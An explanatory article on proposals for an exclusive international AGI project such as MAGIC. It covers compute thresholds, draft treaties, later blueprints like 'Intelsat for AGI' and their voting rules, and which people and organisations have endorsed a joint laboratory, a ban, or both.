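# How governments, AI companies, experts and the public have responded to proposals for an exclusive international AGI project

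## What is an exclusive international AGI project?

An exclusive international AGI project is a proposed body, run jointly by several states, that would be the only one legally allowed to develop artificial intelligence beyond a set limit. Companies and national governments would have to keep their own work below that limit. Several authors have proposed versions since 2023, including Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, who proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in October of that year. Few governments, companies or experts have responded to such a project as a whole. Most have responded only to parts of it, such as a halt to development, an international inspectorate or a shared laboratory, so interpreting their responses fairly requires distinguishing between those parts.

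### AGI, superintelligence and frontier training

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, though definitions vary. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) notes that the term has no single definition and quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that beat humans "at most economically valuable work". *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a research note on a later version of the idea, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), an essay for TIME magazine, defines it as AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks.

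An inspector cannot measure either of these in a model that does not exist yet, so MAGIC, like much AI regulation, relies on a cruder measure, the amount of calculation used to make the model. Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a mass of data. The unit of calculation is the floating point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total over the whole training run. Frontier training means the runs that use the most compute, and that amount has grown quickly. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as the earlier GPT-2. He explains that governments use compute as a stand-in because they often learn what a model can do only after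 someone has trained it.

### The four features of MAGIC

Some weeks before the paper appeared, Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture, described a plain version of the proposal in TIME. His article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, described one secure facility for the riskiest research and a law against anyone else pursuing AGI. In the paper, Hausenloy and colleagues argue that audits and safety tests come once a model exists, but a system might quickly acquire dangerous abilities during training. They argue that someone must therefore monitor the training and be able to abort it. They conclude that a central facility must have a monopoly on development, with a moratorium everywhere else.

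That last step is open to dispute, because the need to intervene early is a reason to control training but does not show that only one body should do it. Belfield also wants oversight before and during training, but in the system he sketches, companies keep building and a regulator would eventually approve each large run in advance.

The paper later gives a better argument for the monopoly. Safer designs are likely to be slower to develop and less capable, a penalty the paper calls a "safety tax", and in a competitive market the unsafe product wins. If that is right, only a developer without rivals can accept that penalty. *Taking control*, another October 2023 paper that calls for MAGIC, similarly argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without getting locked into a race.

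Hausenloy and colleagues describe four features of the consortium. One is exclusivity, which means it would be the only institution in the world allowed to do advanced AI research beyond a defined level. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

The project would focus on safety. Its researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build something equally capable that they could prove safe. They would move slowly to more capable systems only after succeeding, and without proof they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that such safe designs are possible. It also warns that success could be dangerous, because a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest existing models far more powerful.

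The project would have security that the paper compares with that of nuclear weapons systems. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, submit to background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing secrets. The paper gives Singapore as an example of a suitable site, partly because it has good relations with both the US and China. The paper acknowledges that a single closed laboratory might be bad at research, and suggests a looser variant with fewer than ten coordinated labs.

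The project would also be collective. States would found it by treaty, perhaps with the US and China as its champions, and every other country could join. Members would share what it produced, which is expected to be scientific and medical advances first and, much later, profits from general-purpose AI. Because wide membership makes tight security harder, the proposal would let many states take part in the moratorium but only a few in the most sensitive research. It does not specify a voting rule, a budget or a formula for dividing the gains.

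### How the ban on everyone else would work

The paper proposes two limits on training compute, both measured in FLOP. Above the lower limit, a developer would have to report to its government and undergo regular audits. Above the higher one, called the "Horizon Threshold", the law would forbid training by default. A footnote suggests 10^24 FLOP as the size of training run that signatory states should stop.

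Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Each member state would order providers on its territory to block any training run above the limit, and members would verify one another's compliance. The authors think this needs no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. That may be true of customers, but the big cloud providers, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, are also among the few companies Belfield lists as able to pay for frontier training. The firms with the most to lose would therefore be enforcing the limit on themselves.

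In the longer run, the proposal would have members keep a directory of who owns advanced AI chips. Members would also refuse to export the chips, their blueprints or the machines that make them to any state that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

The suggested limit was very low. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts GPT-4 at around 2×10^25 FLOP:

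2×10^25 ÷ 10^24 = 20

GPT-4 was already on the market when the paper appeared, and the proposed limit was a twentieth of the computation OpenAI had used to train it. The leading companies would have had to stop frontier training at once, and could not even have trained GPT-4 again. The consortium would start work at roughly the level newly banned elsewhere. The halt was deliberate, and the paper singles out this "immediate restriction" of outside development as the point on which MAGIC goes further than other proposals for international research institutions.

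Existing rules set higher compute thresholds, for purposes milder than a ban. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act treats a model as a possible "systemic risk" if it was trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Belfield wrote in 2024 that extra scrutiny usually starts at 10^26 FLOP.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP has also become much easier to break since 2023. At the monthly rate that Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre of December 2025 would pass it in under two hours if the whole site were used. Nobody could enforce such a limit by looking for unusually long runs. States would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, which makes the chip directory and the export controls more important than they appear in the original proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues expect better algorithms to get more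 ability from each FLOP, so they propose lowering the limit over time, which would apply it to even more chip owners. Forethought has since proposed a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

The MAGIC paper states in its abstract that it does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws it would need. It presents MAGIC as one possible scenario rather than the only solution. Its conclusion includes a brief guess at how the consortium could come about, in which the US and a few other countries impose moratoriums at home, these grow into a treaty, and the treaty creates the consortium.

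### Four parts, and three neighbouring ideas

The four features describe the consortium as proposed, but responses to it are easier to sort by parts that someone could accept or refuse separately. These parts are a joint developer, a body in which several states build advanced AI together; an outside ban, which forbids everyone else from doing so; a treaty with verification, under which states accept limits and let others check that they keep them; and shared benefits.

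Three better-known ideas contain some of these parts and lack others.

| | Joint developer | Outside ban | Treaty with verification | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERN for AI | Yes | Usually not | Not necessarily | Usually |
| IAEA for AI | No | No | Yes, its main purpose | Sometimes |
| Prohibition treaty | No | Yes, with nobody exempt at the start | Yes | Not essential |

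A "CERN for AI" takes its name from the European particle physics laboratory, where countries pool money for machines that none of them would build alone. People use the label for different proposals. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, uses it for a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies, and he leaves open how far it would replace existing developers and how far it would work alongside them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, use CERN as the model for a smaller joint project on safety research, which would get access to advanced models by agreement with the leading developers and so needs those companies to keep building them. Miotti introduced MAGIC, including its ban, to TIME's readers as a "CERN for AI". The MAGIC paper also cites CERN as a precedent for exclusive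 control, but expense, rather than any treaty, keeps others from running a rival to CERN's large collider.

An "IAEA for AI" would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards for nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps states with peaceful uses. The agency would build nothing itself. In Belfield's version, it would spread the benefits of frontier AI and make sure that development is safe, but it explicitly would not try to prevent that development. This is close to the opposite of a ban on AGI development outside the project, although Hausenloy and colleagues think an auditing body could be useful alongside MAGIC.

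A prohibition treaty would impose the same ban but would not create an international developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict training runs as well as research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips. It would not restrict specialised uses such as medicine. People who favour such a treaty agree with the MAGIC proposal that companies should not build AGI, but they may entirely disagree that a group of governments should build it.

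### What counts as an endorsement

With the parts separated, responses fall into five kinds.

- Someone endorses the whole by accepting both the joint developer and the outside ban, as one scheme. The details of voting, membership and benefits can differ.
- Someone endorses a part by accepting one or more of the four parts without the combination that makes the project exclusive.
- Someone offers an alternative by proposing a different arrangement for the same problem. Belfield does this with a project of the US, its allies and Western companies; he considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable".
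- Someone rejects the idea by arguing against the project itself or against the ban it depends on.
- Where no public statement on the matter has turned up, the entry is "no response found", which is not a refusal.

The MAGIC paper says that a growing number of policymakers and technologists are calling for international bodies to govern AI. A footnote names some of them: UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (in conversation with US President Joe Biden) and Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. Being named there does not show that someone supports an exclusive international AGI project.

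None of the five could have been responding to MAGIC in the sources the paper cites, which date from April to July 2023, because the paper came out in October. They also did not all want the same kind of body. Ho and colleagues, who surveyed the proposals that summer, cite Altman's post on governing superintelligence and a statement by Guterres when discussing an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance. They cite the Nadella interview when discussing a joint safety research project. The MAGIC paper's source for Sunak is a Financial Times report that he would lobby Biden for a British "leadership" role in AI development, which is not a design for an institution. Miotti blurred the difference between a laboratory and an inspectorate when he wrote in TIME that world leaders were calling for "a 'CERN' or 'IAEA for AI'".

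On this evidence, Guterres, Altman and Nadella each endorse part of the proposal, and Sunak endorses part of it at most. Supporting an inspectorate assumes that there will be developers to inspect, and doesn't commit anyone to shutting them down. Hogarth comes closest of the five to MAGIC, since Ho and colleagues cite his essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, among proposals for joint bodies that would develop cutting-edge AI or widen access to it. Their citation is only a footnote, so finding out how much further he went would require reading the essay itself.

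## How have later blueprints changed the proposal?

Most plans published since MAGIC keep its ban on frontier training but change the role of the joint laboratory. Some would create the laboratory only after a long halt. The most detailed recent plan would create it at the start, but would give the US most of the control and have the project build AI faster than companies would have. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the original proposal, now campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

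### From a laboratory to a cap

Miotti's *Taking control* offered recommendations to the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It would keep MAGIC as the world's only AGI project and also make it a regulator.

MAGIC would set the two compute thresholds. A company whose project fell between them could proceed only after convincing a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. This test is stricter than the reports and audits in the original paper.

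Miotti says a company might have to show, for example, that it knows every fact its model has learned, or that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He admits that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this way. A strict regulator would therefore approve nothing in the middle band, so companies would in effect have to stop at the lower threshold.

MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would practice using it. In one suggested drill, officials would arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

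These powers would strengthen MAGIC's monopoly, because the only body allowed to build advanced AI would also decide how far behind everyone else must stay. MAGIC itself could build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely.

Miotti wanted all this to happen quickly. One country would cap compute at home, and a second summit, six months after the British one, would consider a treaty. The plan was for most of the major AI powers to sign within a year, but no such treaty followed.

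He had already drafted a text for them to sign, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). It has the same cap of 10^24 FLOP and sets the lower threshold at 10^21, but it exempts nobody from the cap. States would have to ban developing, possessing or using any system above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. They would also have to ban AGI and superintelligence, however little compute these took. MAGIC's moratorium had covered training runs, whereas a ban on possession and use would also apply to existing models. Read literally, the treaty would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

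The draft treaty leaves the joint laboratory to later negotiations. Article VI commits states to negotiate in good faith over an international agency whose main purpose would be enforcement. The agency would also study very powerful AI, and it could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft does not settle whether the agency could exceed the cap in its own research, or whether lifting the moratorium would free only the agency or everyone else too. The text is therefore compatible with both an agency that has MAGIC's monopoly and one that only inspects and studies.

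Miotti gives no reason for leaving out an exemption. He says he wrote the draft because few people had attempted concrete treaty language, and his introduction describes MAGIC as promising. In *Taking control* he presents the treaty as preparation for an international organisation. The two texts therefore fit together best as stages, with the ban first and the laboratory later.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti presented on a Future of Life Institute podcast (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*), makes the stages explicit. First, new national laws and institutions would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those restrictions from collapsing under rivalry between states. The third stage would develop the science needed for what the plan calls transformative AI under human control. MAGIC's researchers,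 by contrast, would have started work on safe advanced systems as soon as the consortium opened.

It is less clear whether this plan includes an exclusive laboratory. The summary its authors posted online proposes international institutions but does not name a laboratory. In the discussion below it, a reader refers to a body called GUARD and describes the core idea as a kind of Manhattan Project with "a ban on competitors". That suggests an exclusive project, but a reader's interpretation doesn't establish what the plan would allow. The same reader suggests that GUARD sell shares and charge for access to its models to make the industry more likely to accept it.

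The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is a different kind of treaty that could give a joint laboratory a smaller role. The laboratory is one of five bodies that a protocol could create, along with a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a mechanism for settling disputes. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, but the authors say it should eventually bind every country so that none develops AI that puts the rest of humanity at unacceptable risk.

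### The joint project as a way out of a halt

One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that regulating and monitoring large data centres would not easily stop people from finding better algorithms. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, take that problem seriously in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Three years of that progress would multiply what a fixed limit allows:

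3 × 3 × 3 = 27

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve about what previously took 2.7×10^25 FLOP, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. This is why their agreement restricts research as well as training.

The US and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal for everyone, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many firms that have never tried to build a frontier model.

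The authors decided against starting with a joint project. They list it among the existing proposals for avoiding a race, alongside licensing and attempts to outrun rivals, but argue that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until the catastrophic risks have been dealt with. They argue this because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and putting a regulator or an international body in charge would not change that.

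Scher and his colleagues disagree with the MAGIC proposal about the main obstacle. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that a developer without rivals would be free to choose safer methods. Scher and his colleagues think that those methods do not exist yet, so removing the rivals is not enough. The proposals differ less in practice, since MAGIC was also supposed to stop if it could not prove its systems safe. But MAGIC could have worked on GPT-4-level models while everyone else was under the ban, whereas the 2025 agreement would not let anyone train at that scale.

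The halt could last for decades. The authors suggest several conditions for ending it, and say that the details remain open to debate:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems;
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- there is a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

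The last condition is the part of the agreement that most resembles MAGIC, but the resemblance is weak. Other countries could monitor a project that belonged to a single government or company, and its wording does not rule out competing projects.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such agreements could end, considers a global project as an exit condition and assumes that the original restrictions would still apply to everyone outside it. This brings back the exclusive project, but as the successor to a halt. The paper treats the project as only an indirect remedy, because it would make it easier to move resources into safety research, but that research would still have to succeed. It also warns that the project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any one member state.

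### A joint project led by the US

Other authors would also begin with a joint developer, but one formed by the US and its allies, without China as a founding partner. In Belfield's version, these countries would agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips for a shared training cluster. He compares the project to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft with one lead contractor and subcontractors in several participating countries. The partnership could later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Its members would then have something close to an exclusive project, created through purchasing and mergers, whereas MAGIC would have begun with a ban.

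In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out a much fuller design in a Forethought note, which he also posted as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He calls it closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and part of a line of research he does not currently plan to continue. He expects to be wrong about many of the specifics, but wanted a plan concrete enough for people to criticise.

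His first requirement is political feasibility, which explains many of the differences from MAGIC. He also wants at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments. He wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, but the US is unlikely to join unless it gets most of the control.

MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation created to run communications satellites. A companion piece, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, presents Intelsat as evidence that several countries can build a commercial technology together. Intelsat worked under temporary agreements until permanent ones took effect in 1973. MacAskill borrows this approach, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat is a weaker precedent for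 the project's monopoly, because it faced domestic competitors in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five of them, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because advanced chips depend on their industries. MacAskill would encourage China to join as an ordinary member because he presumes the US would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Under MAGIC, by contrast, the US and China would have championed the project jointly.

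The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, to get decisively ahead of competitors. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks that is acceptable if the developer could then stop and start as needed. MAGIC was meant to begin with a halt and proceed slowly, so the two plans for an international monopoly would initially have opposite effects on the speed of development.

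The ban on frontier training outside the project is also softer. In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all such training, but the draft treaty in his appendix would let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed out of the project but respected the limit would receive shares in the project, restricted access to its models at a low price, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from trade in AI.

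### Who would control Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill gives the US 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. He reserves 10% for countries that respect the limit, and others can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals hold non-voting shares.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could pass them alone. Major decisions include which values the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders, so the US would have to persuade five other founders. It could also block any major decision, because everyone else combined would have at most 48% of the votes.

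The two-thirds vote may be a much weaker check than it looks. If every share carries a vote, even all nine founders would only just reach the required 66.7%:

52 + 15 = 67

But others would buy their 23% in stages. Before they bought any, only 77% of the equity would be in anyone's hands, and if votes were counted on that basis, the American share would be:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The US would then have two thirds of the votes by itself. The same could happen later if companies bought nearly all of the 23%, since their shares would carry no votes. The table below assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes.

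| Who is in favour | Share of votes if all equity votes | Share before others buy in | Founders in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52% | 67.5% | 1 of 9 |
| US and five other founders | 61% | 80% | 6 of 9 |
| All nine founders | 67% | 87% | 9 of 9 |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 32% | 8 of 9 |

In the early period, the requirement for six founders' support would be the only voting rule that stopped the US from making major decisions alone. The note's main text includes that rule, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. If only the shares already held are counted, the draft treaty would let the US decide everything alone, including changes to the treaty. That would defeat MacAskill's stated aim of meaningfully constraining American power over the most important decisions.

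Besides the voting rules, he proposes measures to stop the US from seizing the data centres once it has AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. If the technology allows it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six. These measures would matter more than the voting rules in a real dispute, but they depend on technology that may not be ready.

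MacAskill thinks that the US might accept the arrangement because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure the supply of chips. Other countries could also put pressure on the US, for example by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project. He concedes that many of these threats seem very unlikely today. He thinks that they would be more credible, and the project more likely, if leaders believed that AI was about to improve itself extremely quickly. But he thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as just another technology on the scale of electricity or the internet.

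### Miotti's move to prohibition

Miotti's demands have changed more than any other author's here. In 2023 he asked for both a ban and a laboratory. By the end of 2025 he was asking TIME's readers for a ban, and he argued for prohibiting AI that can outsmart and overpower people in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. In June 2026 he published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* in the magazine Persuasion. Its subheading includes the claim that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

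Miotti went into more detail in a September 2026 article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for "pacing", or slowing frontier development while leaving it with the companies. Miotti replied that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence everywhere. He wants the US to ban it at home and pursue an international policy that begins with bilateral agreements. ControlAI, the nonprofit he runs, has given congressional offices a draft bill for the domestic ban. Later that month he argued for prohibition again in a TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

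Miotti's objection in the LBC article, that a slower route still ends at the same danger, would also apply to some people who share his fears. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems involved.

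The ban he now wants is narrower in one respect than the one he proposed in 2023. The original cap would have stopped companies from training another GPT-4. According to the LBC article, ControlAI's bill would prohibit only superintelligence and let other AI development continue, including for defence and economic competition. The article describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and no human could control.

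That description leaves open what should happen if people one day learn to control such systems. MAGIC was supposed to find out how, and the draft treaty would have let its agency lift the moratorium if it succeeded. *A Narrow Path* also looked forward to powerful AI under human control. So up to 2024, Miotti was proposing to postpone further development without ruling it out for good. It is less clear whether he still wants a joint laboratory to carry it out. No statement has turned up in which he withdraws MAGIC, says that it should follow the prohibition, or explains the change of emphasis.

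## Who has endorsed the idea, and how much of it?

The organisations that have endorsed all of MAGIC are the ones where Andrea Miotti, one of its authors, worked. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" and a 2026 plan for international deterrence also combine a joint developer with a ban on development by outsiders. Most other supporters want only a joint laboratory or only a ban, and some of their reasons for wanting one are also reasons not to add the other.

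### The organisations behind MAGIC

Conjecture lists Hausenloy and colleagues' paper among its own research. *Taking control*, which Miotti wrote on behalf of Conjecture and ControlAI, supports all four parts of the proposal. It includes a draft sentence for governments to adopt at the British summit, committing them to an institution with "the exclusive mandate to conduct critical Frontier AI research". These are clear endorsements of Miotti's idea, but they come from his employer and his campaign group.

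The paper's standard for a successful summit was lower than that sentence suggests. In the best of the three outcomes it describes, leaders would agree on limits to scaling, commit to ending the race to AGI, and recognise the urgent need for an organisation to regulate advanced AI. A government could have done all of that without agreeing to build anything.

Much of the paper argues against "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to test their models and manage the risks they find. Miotti objects that these policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. They also let a company break its promises if it thinks a competitor is creating unacceptable risks. These are good reasons to take the decision away from companies, but a regulator that could refuse permission could do that without a laboratory.

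The current version of *Taking control*, dated 30 September 2025, still recommends MAGIC. This is only weak evidence that Miotti still held that view in 2025, because the text treats the November 2023 summit as a future event.

ControlAI now asks for less of the original scheme. Its *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, which keeps the ban and the verified treaty but leaves out the joint developer.

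ControlAI has also praised the Baruch Plan, the closest historical model for MAGIC. Under this 1946 American proposal, an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* presents the plan as the missed alternative to decades of nuclear near-disasters. But it praises the plan as a way to prevent proliferation, which is also the purpose of a prohibition, so the praise does not show that ControlAI still wants an international AI laboratory.

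Ian Hogarth, who was outside these organisations, expressed his support in a Financial Times essay in April 2023, six months before the MAGIC paper. In a passage that *Taking control* quotes, he objected that decisions affecting every life on Earth lay with "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight". Ordinary regulation could also address that objection. However, Ho and colleagues cite the essay among proposals for joint bodies, so Hogarth supported at least that part of the idea. No response from him to MAGIC has turned up.

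### One laboratory or several

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed an international network of independent nonprofit labs in a group of democracies. The labs would build AI to defend people against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals.

Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the labs. The labs' rules would forbid using AI to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing resources. The labs would share any discoveries with safe uses, such as in medicine, with universities and companies.

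Bengio calls this a "Plan B" because he expects regulation to be imperfect and some countries to have weak rules or none. His labs are there in case somebody builds a dangerous system anyway. MAGIC, by contrast, depends on preventing anyone else from building one.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite two of Bengio's other 2023 pieces in suggesting their looser variant, which has several labs. But those labs would still belong to one consortium, and Bengio thinks that putting every lab under a single strong authority would create a single point of failure. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he says his whole design depends on avoiding this. If one lab lost control of its AI, or democracy collapsed in its host country, the other labs would have similarly capable systems to respond with.

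This argument depends on whether a defender can stop an attacker of equal ability. If attacking is much easier, every additional lab is another place where a disaster could start, and a single guarded site would be safer. Bengio says that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that are guaranteed to be safe, and this would be true of each lab he proposes.

His argument is stronger on political power. If one government or faction took control of a consortium with a monopoly on the most capable AI, no rival would have comparable strength. He also worries that strict licensing could give too much power to the few labs allowed to do the most dangerous work. Anyone who shares this worry about concentrated power has a reason to support international research but oppose the ban on work outside the project.

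### Support for a "CERN for AI"

Miles Brundage comes closer to the MAGIC proposal, because he wants to merge frontier efforts into one project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and grows. Its members would first design secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research, and only then scale AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would make that AI available around the world, mostly in weaker versions.

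He shares MAGIC's concern that competing developers have no time to be careful. He proposes that the project get so far ahead that a smaller rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. The project could then slow down when it needed to, without a law to stop everyone else.

Keeping that lead would be difficult. Brundage worries that if everyone in the collaboration knew all of its methods, a leak could help rogue projects keep up. He suggests a trial in which staff know only some of the methods, but too much secrecy might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. If so, the collaboration might have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else. MAGIC would restrict its rivals directly through chip controls. These would be safer if they worked, but far more countries would have to agree to them.

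Brundage also wants to separate control over the most capable AI from its location. He suggests requiring more parties to approve the highest-stakes decisions, and perhaps leaving some decisions to people chosen at random. He does not expect the project to replace private companies entirely, and he leaves military use open. He is "not totally sure" that this is the right overall plan. He therefore supports a joint developer and shared benefits, but does not endorse a ban on outside development.

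Other people use the label "CERN for AI" for a plan to help one region compete. *CERN for AI*, a report from the International Center for Future Generations, argues that Europe is lagging behind the US and China and needs the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models. The report predicts that this would improve Europe's economy, security and strategic autonomy. Such a project would add another frontier developer to the race, and it would be illegal under MAGIC unless Europe kept its models below the compute limit. Support for this kind of CERN for AI is therefore not support for an exclusive project.

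### Support for a ban

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, supports other parts of the idea. *Taking control* cites a 2023 paper in which he argued that humanity should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. He develops the argument in *Keep the Future Human*, where he says that superintelligence would not be controllable. In his view, the US and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build it. They and other countries would then need an agreement with strong verification, so that each could be sure the others were not secretly trying to build it.

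An appendix to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would have an international agency set compute limits with the signatory countries. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if this seemed safe, for example once developers could give provable safety guarantees. MAGIC would also wait for proof of safety before moving to more capable systems, but only its own researchers could then proceed. Under Aguirre's proposal, a higher limit would apply throughout the signatory countries, so private companies might benefit too.

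His more recent demands do not depend on a treaty. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which he issued during that September's UN General Assembly, asks every country to act immediately:

- Companies would need a licence both before developing a system and before releasing it, and would have to guarantee that it was safe and controllable.
- They would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges if it was significant.
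- Governments would halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself.
- Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

These measures would ban some kinds of development but leave the rest to licensed companies. A country could adopt all of them without joining an international project, and Aguirre presents them as practical steps that governments can take now.

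### What signing a mass statement shows

Many people have signed calls for a halt or a prohibition, but signing one does not imply support for MAGIC. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI. Bengio, who signed it, says the aim was to allow time to examine the risks and establish regulation. Six months later he proposed his network of laboratories, so at least one prominent signatory wanted something quite different from a single exclusive developer.

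A short statement two months after the letter said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it proposed none of MAGIC's four parts. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went further and called for prohibition, which is still only part of MAGIC.

A call for prohibition leaves open whether anyone should ever be allowed to continue. People could sign it whether they never want superintelligence to exist, hope that an international laboratory will eventually build it, or hope that private companies will be able to resume, so a signature doesn't show which of these views the signer holds.

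The same caution applies to the politicians who support ControlAI's campaign. They have endorsed a prohibition, and that does not make them supporters of MAGIC just because Miotti wrote it earlier.

### The proposal's uptake

On 23 September 2023 a reader shared Miotti's TIME article about MAGIC on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site that often hosts debates about AI risk, and asked for others' opinions. The post has a reader score of 15. One participant said that what was missing was agreement from the major countries and companies, rather than another design for an institution. This is a fair criticism of the paper, which leaves political feasibility aside.

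Some later writers have suggested that fear of war could bring about that agreement. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that a country facing permanent subordination to a rival's AGI might attack before the rival finished it. Nobody could be sure when the AGI was nearly finished, so governments would have reason to act early. The post concludes that states should move development into a shared programme under multilateral oversight that they can verify.

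A 2026 plan for "multi-sovereign" deterrence explicitly builds on MAGIC and goes into more detail. It would create an international organisation to put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Nobody elsewhere could build or run systems above agreed limits. Concentrating the chips is meant to make cheating easier to detect, because inspectors may struggle to monitor development spread across many data centres.

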